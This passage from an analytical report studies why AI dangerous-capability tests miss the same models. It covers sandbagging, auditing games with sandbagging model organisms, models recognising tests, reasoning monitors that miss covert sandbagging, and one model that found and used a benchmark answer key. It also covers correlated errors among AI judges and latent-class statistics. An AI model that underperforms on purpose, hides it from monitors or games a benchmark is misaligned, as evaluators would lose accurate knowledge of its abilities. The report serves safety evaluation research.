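| 0.8 | 0.582 | 0.0001 |
| 0.9 | 0.341 | 0.000003 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

The AND rule almost never catches a model that recognises half the tests, while the OR rule still catches it 92% of the time. Neither rule catches a model that recognises every test. The OR rule's detection rate falls further in that case, but only because it started higher.

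More tests can help the OR rule as long as recognition is imperfect. If the model recognises each test 90% of the time, OR sensitivity rises from 0.34 with five tests to 0.81 with 20, because the model is more likely to fail to recognise at least one. This works only if the failures to recognise tests are independent. If the model instead has an 80% chance of recognising the whole set and otherwise recognises none of it, perhaps because every test uses the same software, OR sensitivity with five tests is 0.20, compared with 0.582 if it recognised each test independently 80% of the time. Adding tests of the same kind hardly changes the 0.20. AND sensitivity with five tests is 0.066, compared with 0.0001 under independent recognition.

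Anthropic came close to using an AND rule when it decided that Mythos 5.1 fell short of its higher biology threshold, because it gave the experts' judgement more weight than the positive tests. There is no sign that Mythos 5.1 sandbagged, but a model that did could have stayed below the threshold by holding back only with the experts.

### Sandbagging on some tests, or only a little

A model may sandbag in one subject and not in another. Suppose it underperforms on three hacking tests but not on two biology tests, and the evaluator applies a single rule to all five. With an OR rule, the biology tests would catch the model 96% of the time, but an AND rule would never catch it. The sandbagging makes the three hacking tests miss together but creates no covariance between a hacking test and a biology test.

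The biology tests help only if a positive biology result leads to the right response. If a developer chooses its hacking safeguards based on the hacking tests alone, it is relying on three tests that all miss, and the biology results don't show what the model can do to a computer network.

Sandbagging can also be too mild to cause a miss. OpenAI told two of its models, GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol, to underperform on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge. Accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. This drop would turn a positive into a negative if the threshold were 80%, but not if it were 60%.

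A model may also be able to sandbag on some kinds of test but not others. Sol sandbagged on the WMDP questions, but its results on an internal software-engineering benchmark showed no sandbagging even when OpenAI asked for it. That benchmark had only 50 tasks, with three attempts at each. Differences like this weaken the correlation between misses, though an evaluator would have to measure them for each new model.

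### The auditing game

Taylor and colleagues from AISI, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic tested whether investigators could find sandbagging models. A red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and chose tests of general reasoning, programming, hacking, science knowledge and noughts and crosses. The red team could switch the sandbagging off, which showed that the models still had the hidden ability. Of the two sandbagging models, Cedar underperformed on many of the tests and Oak only on hacking.

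A blue team had to identify the sandbagging models without knowing how the red team had made them. To win, it had to assign a sandbagging probability of at least 90% to every sandbagging model and at most 50% to every harmless one. The red team had given some models odd habits that had no effect on their scores but might look suspicious.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours. It could read the models' answers, vary the prompts and examine the models' internal activity, but it couldn't train them. It classified one model out of five correctly. It suspected all three harmless models and wrote that only Cedar, which was sandbagging, should be released. Its correct classification of Oak was partly luck, because the team was 92% confident that Oak was sandbagging on general reasoning, where it wasn't, and 75% confident about hacking, where it was. Readings of internal activity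 pointed to Cedar, but similar readings raised false alarms about other models, and the blue team didn't trust the method.

In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. It now identified Cedar and lowered its suspicion of one harmless model enough to count as correct. But it also lowered its probability for Oak to 49%, so its final score was two out of five, below the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

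### Training on one correct demonstration

Training was much better at restoring performance than at identifying sandbagging. The blue team restored Cedar's full performance by training it repeatedly on one correct demonstration of a test question. The team had no time to try this on Oak's hacking test, but the researchers did so after the game, and Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points. Sandbagging had lowered Oak's score by only 13 points, so the demonstration probably also taught it something new.

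Harmless models sometimes improved too. One gained 10 points on the science questions, and the blue team wrongly continued to suspect it. To determine whether a model was sandbagging, an investigator has to know whether its improvement came from hidden ability or better elicitation. The distinction doesn't matter to an evaluator who only wants to know what the model can do.

After training on a science question, Cedar improved by 17 points on hacking and 41 points on noughts and crosses, but Oak barely improved on hacking after training on other tasks. Training on one task could therefore largely fix Cedar, the model whose sandbagging would make the most tests miss together, although training on noughts and crosses did not carry over to its other tests. To restore the performance of a narrowly sandbagging model like Oak, the evaluator has to train it on the kind of test it is failing.

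The two rules also differ in how many tests the evaluator has to repair to catch a sandbagging model. Suppose a model sandbags on all five tests and training restores its performance on one, giving that test its usual 80% chance of catching the model. OR sensitivity for this model rises from 0 to 0.80. AND sensitivity stays at 0 until the evaluator repairs all five tests, when it returns to 0.328.

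Two sandbagging models, both derived from Llama 3.3 70B, are a small basis for general conclusions. Only one blue team took part, so the results cannot give a detection rate. In an easier practice game with five other models, the same approach caught one of two sandbagging models and raised no false alarms. The outcome depends on how hard the red team tries.

The red team also trained these models directly to underperform, so they never had to reason about when to do it. Taylor and colleagues expect that a model which had to reason about this might be easier to catch, because investigators could read its reasoning, or harder, if it adapted to their methods. Such a model might also perform well during training and go back to underperforming elsewhere. The tests also had clear right answers, whereas for open-ended work such as research, evaluators may have no correct demonstration to train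 on.

### How well models recognise tests

A model could underperform on every dangerous subject, whether or not anyone was testing it, but then ordinary users couldn't access its abilities in those subjects either. To hide an ability from evaluators and still use it elsewhere, the model has to tell tests from ordinary use, which researchers call evaluation awareness.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models distinguish tests from real use. Each model was asked up to five questions about where a transcript came from, using 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The discrimination score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. Scores ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89,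 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest. More recent models such as Astra were not among the 12.

A score of 0.89 is well above chance, but a sandbagging model would still face a trade-off between missed tests and false alarms. If its ratings for tests and for real use follow bell curves of equal width, a cutoff low enough to recognise 95% of tests would also misclassify about 46% of real use as tests. With a score of 0.76, the figure would be about 74%. With a cutoff that low, a model that underperformed whenever it classified something as a test would spoil a lot of ordinary work. It would spoil much less if it underperformed only on dangerous subjects, which most users never ask about.

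Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit, since a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. This assumes that the model answers honestly, but it could sandbag on this test too. The scores also depend on the transcripts. In one experiment, the choice of AI model to write the real-use transcripts explained 11.25% of the variance in ratings, so models were responding partly to writing style.

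### Some tests are easier to recognise than others

In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) measured test recognition without asking the model about it. They trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to put a particular symbol in its answer whenever it took the prompt to be a test. The next table shows how often the symbol appeared when the prompt gave no extra hints.

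| Source of prompts | Type | Answers with the symbol |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice knowledge | 90.8% |
| TruthfulQA | Questions about common misconceptions | 89.4% |
| BBH | Reasoning problems | 60.6% |
| WildChat | Real conversations | 7.7% |
| AgentHarm | Harmful multi-step tasks | 1.1% |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests | 0.0% |

If recognition varied this much in a sandbagging model, its misses would be concentrated in the quizzes, and a multi-step task would usually catch it. But the symbol probably understates recognition of the harmful requests. Before the training, the same model had mentioned in its reasoning that it was being tested on 14% of the HarmBench prompts. Needham and colleagues (2025), whom Li and colleagues cite, also found that models were especially good at recognising multi-step tasks as tests when asked directly, with discrimination scores of up to 0.95.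 An evaluator shouldn't assume that a model won't recognise a test just because it doesn't look like a quiz.

Developers usually measure awareness by counting how often a model mentions in its written reasoning that it may be in a test, which gives only a lower bound. Donnelly and colleagues cite a comparison by AISI in which Claude Opus 4.6 recognised 45.5% of tests when asked afterwards, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Yet the share of cases in which the model mentioned being tested without being asked fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, so awareness would have appeared to fall if measured only by unprompted mentions. Donnelly and colleagues also tried three families of methods for detecting unspoken recognition from the model's internal activity, but none worked reliably.

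### What OpenAI and Anthropic found in 2026

OpenAI compared Astra and Sol on 54,218 simulated coding tasks based on its employees' real work. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found much higher rates in tests designed to provoke deception and sabotage. Astra showed this awareness in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum, compared with 27.7% at the high setting for GPT-5.5, an older OpenAI model. Apollo had only three days to test Astra, and it concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

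OpenAI's experiments on sandbagging tested whether Astra could hide it, not whether it would do so unprompted. When OpenAI told Sol and Astra to sandbag on WMDP and avoid detection, a program that reads their reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's sandbagged answers but fewer than 11% of Astra's. On the software benchmark, it caught none of Astra's. When OpenAI told Astra only that its reasoning was being monitored, Astra did not try to hide the sandbagging. OpenAI concluded that if the model tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

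That conclusion seems fair, although the 11% applies to single answers. A drop of 15.9 points on 400 questions means at least 64 sandbagged answers, so a monitor that caught a tenth of them would flag about six. Whether an investigator would notice depends on how often the monitor also flags honest mistakes. The result on the software benchmark was zero, so there is no reason to expect detection there.

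Claude Sonnet 5, released in June, voiced awareness of being tested in about 6% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated audit of its behaviour, substantially more than earlier models did. Most of those transcripts came from the most extreme scenarios. The model could distinguish wholly invented conversations from real ones, but on some measures it had trouble when Anthropic built the scenarios from real sessions. Anthropic reports that awareness has had "only modest behavioral effects" so far, but considers the trend worth watching closely.

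### Recognition without underperformance

A model that recognises a test may behave no differently, or may even score higher. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident in which Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that it was probably taking a web-research benchmark, found the answer key and used it. On a dangerous-capability test, the same behaviour would make a positive result more likely.

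Researchers have also changed models' awareness of being tested to see whether their behaviour changes, with mixed results. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo in which suppressing a model's reasoning about being tested led to more covert misbehaviour, and adding such reasoning led to less. Donnelly and colleagues cite an experiment by Knecht and colleagues (2026) in which adding or removing remarks about being tested had at most small effects on open models' answers. In OpenAI's coding simulation, Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model had voiced awareness of being tested, the reduction was about 57%, so voiced awareness does not explain the improvement.

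These results mostly concern how models behave, and a model that behaves better when it recognises a test might not be hiding any of its abilities. Anthropic's work on Opus 4.5 bears more directly on dangerous capabilities. Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representations of being in a test, and separately its representations of refusal, while it answered questions about laboratory protocols and DNA cloning. Neither change significantly affected the model's scores. If the model had been sandbagging because it recognised the test, the first change should have raised its scores.

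Anthropic also had another Claude model check 1,000 transcripts from Opus 4.5's dangerous-capability tests. Apart from refusals on one DNA test, every flagged case that a researcher reviewed was the checker's mistake. Anthropic acknowledges that this method would probably miss subtle sandbagging that the model never put into words, but it thought a model of that generation was unlikely to sandbag consistently without sometimes revealing its intentions. That argument is weaker for Astra, which is much better at controlling what its reasoning reveals.

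The clearest examples of sandbagging in this work therefore come from models that researchers had trained or told to do it. They show that sandbagging is possible and can be hard to detect, but they don't provide an estimate of how many dangerous models would sandbag on their own. The 10% in this section's first table is only illustrative.

Vishwarupe and colleagues prove that a score averaged over test-like and realistic settings cannot reveal whether a model behaves differently in the two. In their example, one model always shows a given behaviour in test-like settings and never in realistic ones, while another shows it half the time in both. If the trials are split evenly between the settings, both models average 50%, and running the same tests more often won't distinguish them. To do that, an evaluator has to give each model the same tasks in both settings and compare its results in one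 with its results in the other.

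## Measuring how often tests miss together

The simplest way to measure correlated errors is to run two tests on many cases with known answers and count how often both are wrong. McDonnell, Singh and colleagues (2026) did this in *Harnessing Disagreement* with two programs that sort network traffic by how serious a threat it poses. On 82,332 labelled records, one program was wrong 19.3% of the time and the other 19.7%. If their errors were independent, both would have been wrong on 3.8% of records. Both were wrong on 13.4%, which gives a phi of 0.612 (95% interval 0.605 to 0.619). One program combines the votes of 500 decision trees and the other looks up the most similar past records, but both were trained on the same data and used the same features.

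Nobody has anywhere near 82,332 AI systems known to be dangerous or safe. The closest large measurements are of AI models that act as judges, because researchers can give a judge thousands of items with known answers.

### One grader for every test

Many tests produce long answers that a simple program can't mark, so evaluators have another AI model judge them. If the same model judges every test in a set, its mistakes can act as a hidden condition shared by all the tests. Mythos 5, for example, lost credit on a virology task because it left small steps out of its answers. A judge that penalised short answers would lower such a model's score on every test it graded.

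Suppose a quarter of dangerous models write this way, and the grader's habit lowers each test's sensitivity for them from 0.9 to 0.5. Each test still has an overall sensitivity of 0.80, but the covariance between the tests' misses is 0.25 × 0.75 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.03, which gives a miss correlation of 0.19.

Evaluators can check whether a shared grader makes tests miss together without having any dangerous models, because the grader's mistakes can be found in the answers it graded. Experts can regrade a sample of answers from each test and check whether the grader rejected good answers from the same models on every test. Giving each test a different grader helps only if the graders make different mistakes, and several studies in 2026 measured whether AI judges do so.

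### Twenty-eight models as judges

In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) asked 28 language models to approve or reject items in four tasks: 400 factual claims, 400 worked solutions to mathematics problems, 357 short programs and 400 answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. Half of the solutions contained a planted arithmetic error, and 157 of the programs contained a small change that made them fail an official test. Each model judged every item four times, once with no randomness in its output and three times with some, for a total of 174,384 votes.

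In this setting, approving a bad item is a miss and rejecting a good one is a false alarm. A committee that requires every judge's approval to accept an item therefore uses an OR rule.

Li and Hai report latent correlations, which are not the same as phi. They imagine that each judge gives every item a hidden score and approves the item if the score is below a cutoff. The score has a part that all the judges share and a part of the judge's own:

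score = √ρ × shared part + √(1 − ρ) × own part.

Both parts follow a standard bell curve, and ρ (rho), the latent correlation, is the correlation between two judges' hidden scores. Nobody observes these scores, so researchers estimate ρ by finding the value that would make two judges err together as often as they did.

Phi, the correlation between the verdicts, is smaller than the latent correlation, just as the thyroid tests' misses were less correlated than the hormone levels. The size of the difference depends on the error rate. The next table assumes a latent correlation of 0.6 between two judges with the same miss rate.

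| Miss rate of each judge | Phi | Both miss, if independent | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 25% | 35% |
| 20% | 0.37 | 4% | 9.9% |
| 5% | 0.27 | 0.25% | 1.6% |

Someone who mistook the 0.6 for a phi coefficient would overestimate the covariance. For two tests that each have a sensitivity of 0.80, they would calculate 0.096 instead of 0.059.

Among openly available models from different families, the average latent correlation was about 0.58 on good items and 0.60 on bad ones, with most pairs between 0.24 and 0.85. Repeated samples from one model had a median correlation of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84, so asking the same model again adds very little. Taking the majority of three samples reduced the average loss by only 0.001. After adjusting for ability and task, Li and Hai found no clear evidence that models from the same family were more correlated on bad items than models from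 different families. They left out judges that approved or rejected nearly everything, because a correlation can't be estimated reliably from so few disagreements.

A latent correlation of 0.6 greatly increases the miss rate of an OR rule with many tests. Under this model of hidden scores, an OR rule combining five tests, each with a sensitivity of 0.80, would miss about 3.6% of dangerous systems, more than 100 times the rate under independence.

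### Does modelling the correlation help?

Li and Hai estimated error rates and correlations from the odd-numbered items and used them to predict how well committees of three to nine judges would do on the even-numbered ones. They measured loss as the share of good items a committee rejected plus a weight, from 0.25 to 4, times the share of bad items it accepted. Predictions that assumed independence scored 0.840 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Using the same correlation for all the judges in a committee raised the score to 0.906, and using a separate correlation for each pair raised it to 0.967.

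They also used the predictions to decide how many approvals a committee should require. Multiplied by 100, the average losses were as follows.

| How the committee's threshold was chosen | Loss |
|---|---|
| Simple majority | 60.25 |
| Adjusted for the costs of errors, assuming independence | 52.50 |
| Adjusted for costs and correlations | 50.77 |

More than four fifths of the improvement came from accounting for how bad each kind of error is. Modelling the correlations reduced the loss by another 1.73 (95% interval 0.68 to 2.33), although it changed the chosen threshold in about 41% of cases. So correlation mattered much more for predicting how a committee would perform than for choosing its rule. That may not hold when misses are considered extremely harmful. If one model in ten is dangerous, the study's highest weight makes a miss 36 times as bad as a false alarm, and some evaluators would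 put the ratio far higher.

Li and Hai estimated the correlations separately for good and bad items, which can affect how to interpret a unanimous vote. In one of their theoretical examples, nine judges make errors that are more correlated on bad items than on good ones. Approval by all nine is then weaker evidence that an item is good than approval by exactly eight, because the judges may all have made the same mistake.

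### Nine judges and two votes

The panel of nine AI judges that Ghanem and Al-Bander discuss comes from Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026). The judges decided whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted the majority view of 100 human annotators as the right answer. The judges were wrong on 28% to 36% of items, and the average phi between their errors was 0.391, which gives an effective number of 2.18. On two other sets of 1,000 items, the effective numbers were 2.35 and 2.48.

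All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. The effective number is a poor guide here, as it was for the 1% blind spot, but this time its estimate is too high instead of too low. Raising the average error rate of 0.325 to the power of the effective number, 2.18, gives 86 items.

Kohli tested how much of the correlation came from some items being harder than others by shuffling each judge's errors among items with similar levels of disagreement among the human annotators. The average phi fell to 0.06, so difficulty for humans accounts for little of the 0.391, though items may be hard for AI models in other ways. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the phi to 0.456, perhaps because their reasoning led them to the same mistakes.

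A faulty answer key can also make judges appear to err together. If annotators split 52 to 48 and all nine judges choose the minority label, all nine are counted as wrong. Kohli acknowledges that the majority label may not be "correct" on such items. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the effective number rose only to 2.67, so ambiguous items can't fully explain the joint errors.

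### Stronger judges share more of their errors

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied AI judges that pick the better of two answers. Their main panel had ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.21, which made the panel equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. They also tested three much stronger models from different companies: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. These models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independence predicts. Each strong model made only about 30 errors on the 400 items, so the correlation is fairly uncertain (95% interval 0.42 to 0.68).

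The average correlation between strong and weak judges was only 0.07. This is partly because phi can't reach 1 for judges with different error rates, but with these rates it could still have reached about 0.5, so the two kinds of judge seem to make different mistakes. Hossain and colleagues also tested the effect of a faulty answer key by flipping up to 10% of the labels at random. The ten-judge correlation stayed between 0.208 and 0.226, so random mistakes in the key are evidently not a serious problem, though systematic ones might be.

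Judges of harmful content make correlated errors too. In *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, Hu and Qu (2026) had six open models label text as safe or unsafe, and flagged an item if at least four of them called it unsafe. Judging alone, the models falsely flagged 36.4% of harmless items on average. If their errors were independent, the panel would have falsely flagged 8.6% of these items, but it flagged 21.6%.

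Hu and Qu then inserted a message in which six fictional peers gave the wrong label. The average false alarm rate rose to 87.5%, and the panel flagged every harmless item. This time the independence formula predicted the panel's result almost exactly. The message had raised every model's error rate. Similarly, a token budget too small for every dangerous model lowers every test's sensitivity, and a misleading line in a shared grading guide could raise the error rates of graders that were otherwise independent.

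### From judges to capability tests

These studies are good evidence that several AI graders should not count as independent checks of the same answers. Using their correlations in the formula for an OR rule over capability tests would be a mistake, because the cases are different. In Li and Hai's study, a case is one claim or program, and the correlation measures whether two judges tend to misjudge the same ones. For capability tests, a case is a whole AI system, so even ten thousand graded answers from one system are a single case and provide almost no evidence about whether two tests would miss the same dangerous systems.

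Judges and capability tests also err for different reasons. A judge errs because an item is confusing or because its training taught it something false. A capability test may miss because the token budget ran out, a filter blocked the questions or the system sandbagged, meaning it underperformed on purpose. Judges assessing false claims face no such deliberate evasion. The studies of judges therefore can't settle whether the correlation between tests is higher or lower than between judges. It could be higher if one cause of misses affects the whole set of tests, or lower if the tests need very different skills.

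### Model organisms as known cases

To measure joint misses directly, evaluators need dangerous systems to test. They can collect models that have shown a dangerous ability after an unusually thorough effort to draw it out, then check how many of them the ordinary tests miss. This method can understate joint misses because the collection leaves out any model whose ability nobody has managed to draw out. In the earlier example, 15% of dangerous models are in a shared blind spot and each test has a sensitivity of 0.80. If the thorough effort has the same blind spot, the collection contains only the other 85%. Each test then appears to catch 94% of dangerous models, and two tests together appear to catch 99.7% when they actually catch 84.7%.

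Model organisms avoid this problem. These are models that researchers have deliberately given a flaw, so they know the flaw is there without relying on any test. Examples include the sandbagging models that Taylor and colleagues trained for their auditing game. An evaluator would build many such models, run the whole set of tests on each with the usual scaffold and budget, and count the misses in a two-by-two table. Telling an existing model to sandbag, as OpenAI did with Astra, applies the same idea and takes less work.

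But model organisms may not resemble dangerous models that arise by accident. Researchers can build only the flaws they have thought of. They also often train the flaw directly, as in the auditing game, so organisms may behave differently from models that developed the flaw in ordinary training. If organisms are cruder than accidental cases, they will be easier to catch and the measured rate of joint misses will be too low. The rate could be too high if a skilled red team designs the organisms to evade every test.

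In the formula for a hidden condition, δ = p(1 − p)d₁d₂, d₁ and d₂ are the amounts by which the condition lowers each test's sensitivity. Evaluators can measure both by testing organisms with and without the condition. They can't measure *p*, the share of future dangerous models that will have the condition, because they chose how many organisms to give it to. In the earlier example, each test caught 90% of models without the condition and 40% of models with it. Both tests would miss 2.8% of dangerous models if 5% had the condition, 8% if 20% had it and 18.5% if half did. It would be more honest to publish the miss rates for each kind of organism, and let readers supply their own value of *p*, than to publish one average.

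### How many trials are enough

Suppose an evaluator tests *n* known dangerous models and at least one test catches each of them. The true rate of joint misses could still be above zero. If it were *m*, the chance of no joint miss in *n* independent trials would be (1 − m)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, the evaluator can rule out any value of *m* that makes this chance less than 5%. The next table gives the number of trials needed to rule out a given value of *m* if no joint miss occurs, and if one does.

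| Joint miss rate is below | Trials needed with no joint miss | Trials needed with one joint miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

If *n* trials produce no joint miss, the upper limit on the joint miss rate is approximately 3/*n*. This works for any number of tests and requires no assumption about how their misses are correlated.

The bound assumes that the trials are independent, but model organisms usually aren't. If researchers make 300 organisms by applying ten training recipes 30 times each, and organisms from the same recipe always behave alike, they have only ten independent trials. Catching all 300 would then show that the joint miss rate is below 26%, not below 1%. Running the tests 300 times on a single organism gives no information about other models. The bound also applies only to models like the ones in the sample.

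Measuring the correlation between two tests' misses can take even more models than bounding their joint misses. If the misses are independent, the correlation (phi) measured on *n* dangerous models will usually fall within about 2/√n of zero. With 100 models, a measured correlation of 0.15 could easily be chance. A true correlation of 0.04, which the 1% blind spot produces, would take about 2,400 dangerous models to distinguish from zero.

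Counting the cases that every test misses works much better here. With the 1% blind spot, all five tests miss about 1.03% of dangerous models, so about 95% of random samples of 299 dangerous models would include at least one that all five miss. If the tests were independent, only about 9% of samples would. An evaluator with a limited number of known cases should therefore run all five tests on each case and record all five results together, instead of measuring the tests in pairs on different cases.

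### Estimating accuracy without knowing the truth

Doctors often have no perfect test for an illness, so they have developed methods for judging imperfect ones. One of these, the latent class model, assumes that there are two hidden groups, here dangerous and safe, and finds the group sizes and test accuracies that best explain the observed results. If the tests err independently within each group, all of the agreement between them must come from the truth. With three such tests, researchers can work out from the pattern of agreement how closely each test follows the truth, without knowing the truth for any particular case.

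This works only if the data provide at least as many independent numbers as there are unknowns. Two tests sort cases into four cells, whose shares add up to 1, so they supply three independent numbers. Even if the tests' errors are independent, there are five unknowns: the share of dangerous cases, two sensitivities and two specificities. Under the same assumption, three tests supply seven numbers for seven unknowns. This is why the "rule of three" that Fanshawe and colleagues mention calls for at least three test results per patient.

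Correlation between tests adds unknowns without adding data. Ling, Pai and colleagues (2014), in *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test*, note that including the covariances δ and σ for two tests gives seven unknowns, with still only three numbers to estimate them from. Adding more tests doesn't solve this if any of them may be correlated. Five tests supply 31 numbers, but the model has 63 unknowns, made up of 11 basic ones and 26 correction terms in each of the two groups. Statisticians call such a model unidentified, which means many different sets of values fit the data equally well.

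The earlier example of 1,000 models shows why. An evaluator who doesn't know which models are dangerous sees only that both tests were positive on about 66, exactly one on about 118, and neither on about 816. The next table gives two explanations of these results.

| | Independent misses | Correlated misses |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | 100 | 120 |
| Dangerous models that both tests miss | 4 | 24 |
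| Sensitivity of each test | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Miss correlation | 0 | 0.4 |
| OR sensitivity | 0.96 | 0.80 |

The only difference is that 20 more of the 816 models with two negative results are dangerous. No one could detect this from the test results, even by running the same tests on a million models.

Dendukuri and Joseph found this problem in data on 162 Cambodian refugees in Canada, who had two tests for a parasitic worm. A stool examination was positive for 40 people and a blood test for 125. The data fit equally well if 25% of the refugees were infected and the stool test was perfect, if 77% were infected and the blood test was perfect, or if everyone was infected.

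To choose between such explanations, Dendukuri and Joseph added prior information: specialists' estimates of the likely range for each test's accuracy. A model of two tests with covariances has seven unknowns and needs useful prior information on at least four of them. Assuming independence, they estimated that 76% of the refugees were infected and that the blood test had a sensitivity of 0.89. When they allowed for positive covariance, the estimates became 85% and 0.83. The interval for the 85% estimate ran from 54% to 99%, so the conclusion that most refugees were infected was much firmer than any particular number. In most statistical work, enough data eventually outweigh the prior information, but Dendukuri and Joseph point out that here it still affects the results however many people take the tests.

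Evaluators of dangerous AI systems have little good prior information, since the sensitivities are what they most want to learn. In *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021) tried to avoid formal prior information by alternating between estimating the accuracies and the dependence, though their method still needs reasonable starting values. In their simulations, it did better than the Bayesian method when the starting accuracies were wrong but worse when the assumed dependence was wrong.

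### Checking for correlation from the results alone

Fitting a model that assumes independence and then examining its errors can be an unreliable way to find out which tests are correlated. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* (Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones, 2024) evaluated this approach on simulated results from four tests. Only tests 1 and 2 were correlated, and only among people with the disease. Across 504 combinations of accuracy, correlation and sample size, three standard checks identified the correct pair 10% to 12% of the time and wrongly pointed to tests 3 and 4 between 50% and 65% of the time.

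The model's estimates of who was ill probably depended mostly on the agreement between tests 1 and 2. Tests 3 and 4 still agreed with each other because both detected the disease, but the model could no longer account for that agreement. It also typically overestimated the sensitivities of the two correlated tests, by a median of 0.094 and sometimes by almost 0.4. In AI evaluations, two tests that miss the same problems could likewise appear to confirm each other, making a more independent test that disagrees with them look inaccurate.

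Newer methods help if the analyst already knows which tests are correlated. In *Latent Class Log-Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026) got much better estimates than the independence model when they specified the right pairs. When they had the model search through all the pairs, it worked reasonably well if the correlations were confined to one group, but often failed to converge if the pattern was more complex. These methods also have trouble with AI judges. On one of Kohli's datasets, a latent class method combined the nine judges' votes with 70.7% accuracy, against 72.0% for a simple majority.

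### Reporting the whole range

When nobody can measure the covariance, an evaluator can still calculate the combined accuracy for every value the covariance could take. Suppose one organisation has measured a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95 for one test, and another has measured 0.70 and 0.90 for a second test. The organisations used different models, so neither has a record of how often the tests fail together. The limits given earlier put δ between −0.15 × 0.30 = −0.045 and 0.70 − 0.595 = 0.105, and σ between −0.005 and 0.045.

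| | Lowest possible | If independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR sensitivity | 0.85 | 0.955 | 1 |
| OR specificity | 0.85 | 0.855 | 0.90 |
| AND sensitivity | 0.55 | 0.595 | 0.70 |
| AND specificity | 0.95 | 0.995 | 1 |

If 10% of models are dangerous and the tests err independently, a model that both tests clear has a 0.6% chance of being dangerous. Over the full range of δ and σ, that chance runs from zero to 1.9%. Nearly all of the spread comes from δ. With δ at its maximum, moving σ across its range changes the chance only from 1.9% to 1.8%. An evaluator deciding whether to clear a model should therefore put most of the effort into measuring joint misses.

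An evaluator with good reason to think the tests don't have opposite weaknesses can exclude negative covariances, which lowers the top of the OR sensitivity range to 0.955. Dendukuri and Joseph excluded them, and suggest varying the covariance across its plausible range to see how much the conclusions change. In their data, raising both covariances from zero to the maximum increased the estimated share of infected refugees from 77% to 91%.

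The table treats each test's own accuracy as exact. If the 0.85 came from catching 34 of 40 known dangerous models, its 95% interval runs from about 0.71 to 0.93, so the evaluator can't confidently claim an OR sensitivity above 0.71. Running both tests on the same 40 models would measure the OR sensitivity directly. If 3 of the 40 got past both, the estimate would be 0.925, with a 95% interval from about 0.80 to 0.97 that includes the effect of any correlation.

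## Choosing tests and rules when misses are correlated

An evaluator whose tests miss the same systems can add another test, repair the existing ones or change the rule that combines them. The earlier blind-spot example lets us compare these options. Two tests each have a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, and both always miss the same 15% of dangerous models, so the OR rule has a sensitivity of 0.847.

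### Three ways to improve the same two tests

| Change | OR sensitivity | OR specificity, independent false alarms | OR specificity, correlated false alarms | Chance that a cleared model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.847 | 0.903 | 0.926 | 1.8% |
| Three more tests of the same kind | 0.850 | 0.774 | 0.890 | 2.1% |
| One test with a sensitivity of 0.50, unaffected by the blind spot | 0.924 | 0.857 | 0.880 | 1.0% |
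| Blind spot reduced to 5% | 0.947 | 0.903 | 0.926 | 0.7% |

In the fourth column, false alarms are assumed to have a correlation of 0.5 among tests of the same kind (with a beta-binomial pattern), and the unaffected test's false alarms are assumed to be independent of the others. In the last column, 100 of 1,000 models are assumed to be dangerous, and all false alarms are assumed to be independent.

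The weak test helps because it catches half of the dangerous models that the first two miss, which cuts the joint miss rate from 15.3% to 7.6%. Even a test that caught only 2% of dangerous models, at the same rate inside and outside the blind spot, would raise OR sensitivity more than any number of additional tests of the original kind.

Nearly all of this gain comes from dangerous models in the blind spot. A test that caught half of these models and no others would have an overall sensitivity of 0.075, and most evaluators would discard it. Yet it would raise OR sensitivity to 0.922. A new test's overall sensitivity is therefore a poor guide to what it adds, which depends on the share it catches of the dangerous models that the existing tests miss.

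Reducing the blind spot to 5% works best here because it improves both tests. Each test still catches 94.1% of the models outside the blind spot, and its overall sensitivity rises from 0.80 to 0.894. A new test unaffected by the blind spot would need a sensitivity of about 0.65 to match this. If the blind spot comes from a small token budget, a larger budget for every test might be enough. The table assumes that the repair causes no false alarms, which may be optimistic. For example, extra attempts give a safe model more chances to pass by luck when the grader is noisy.

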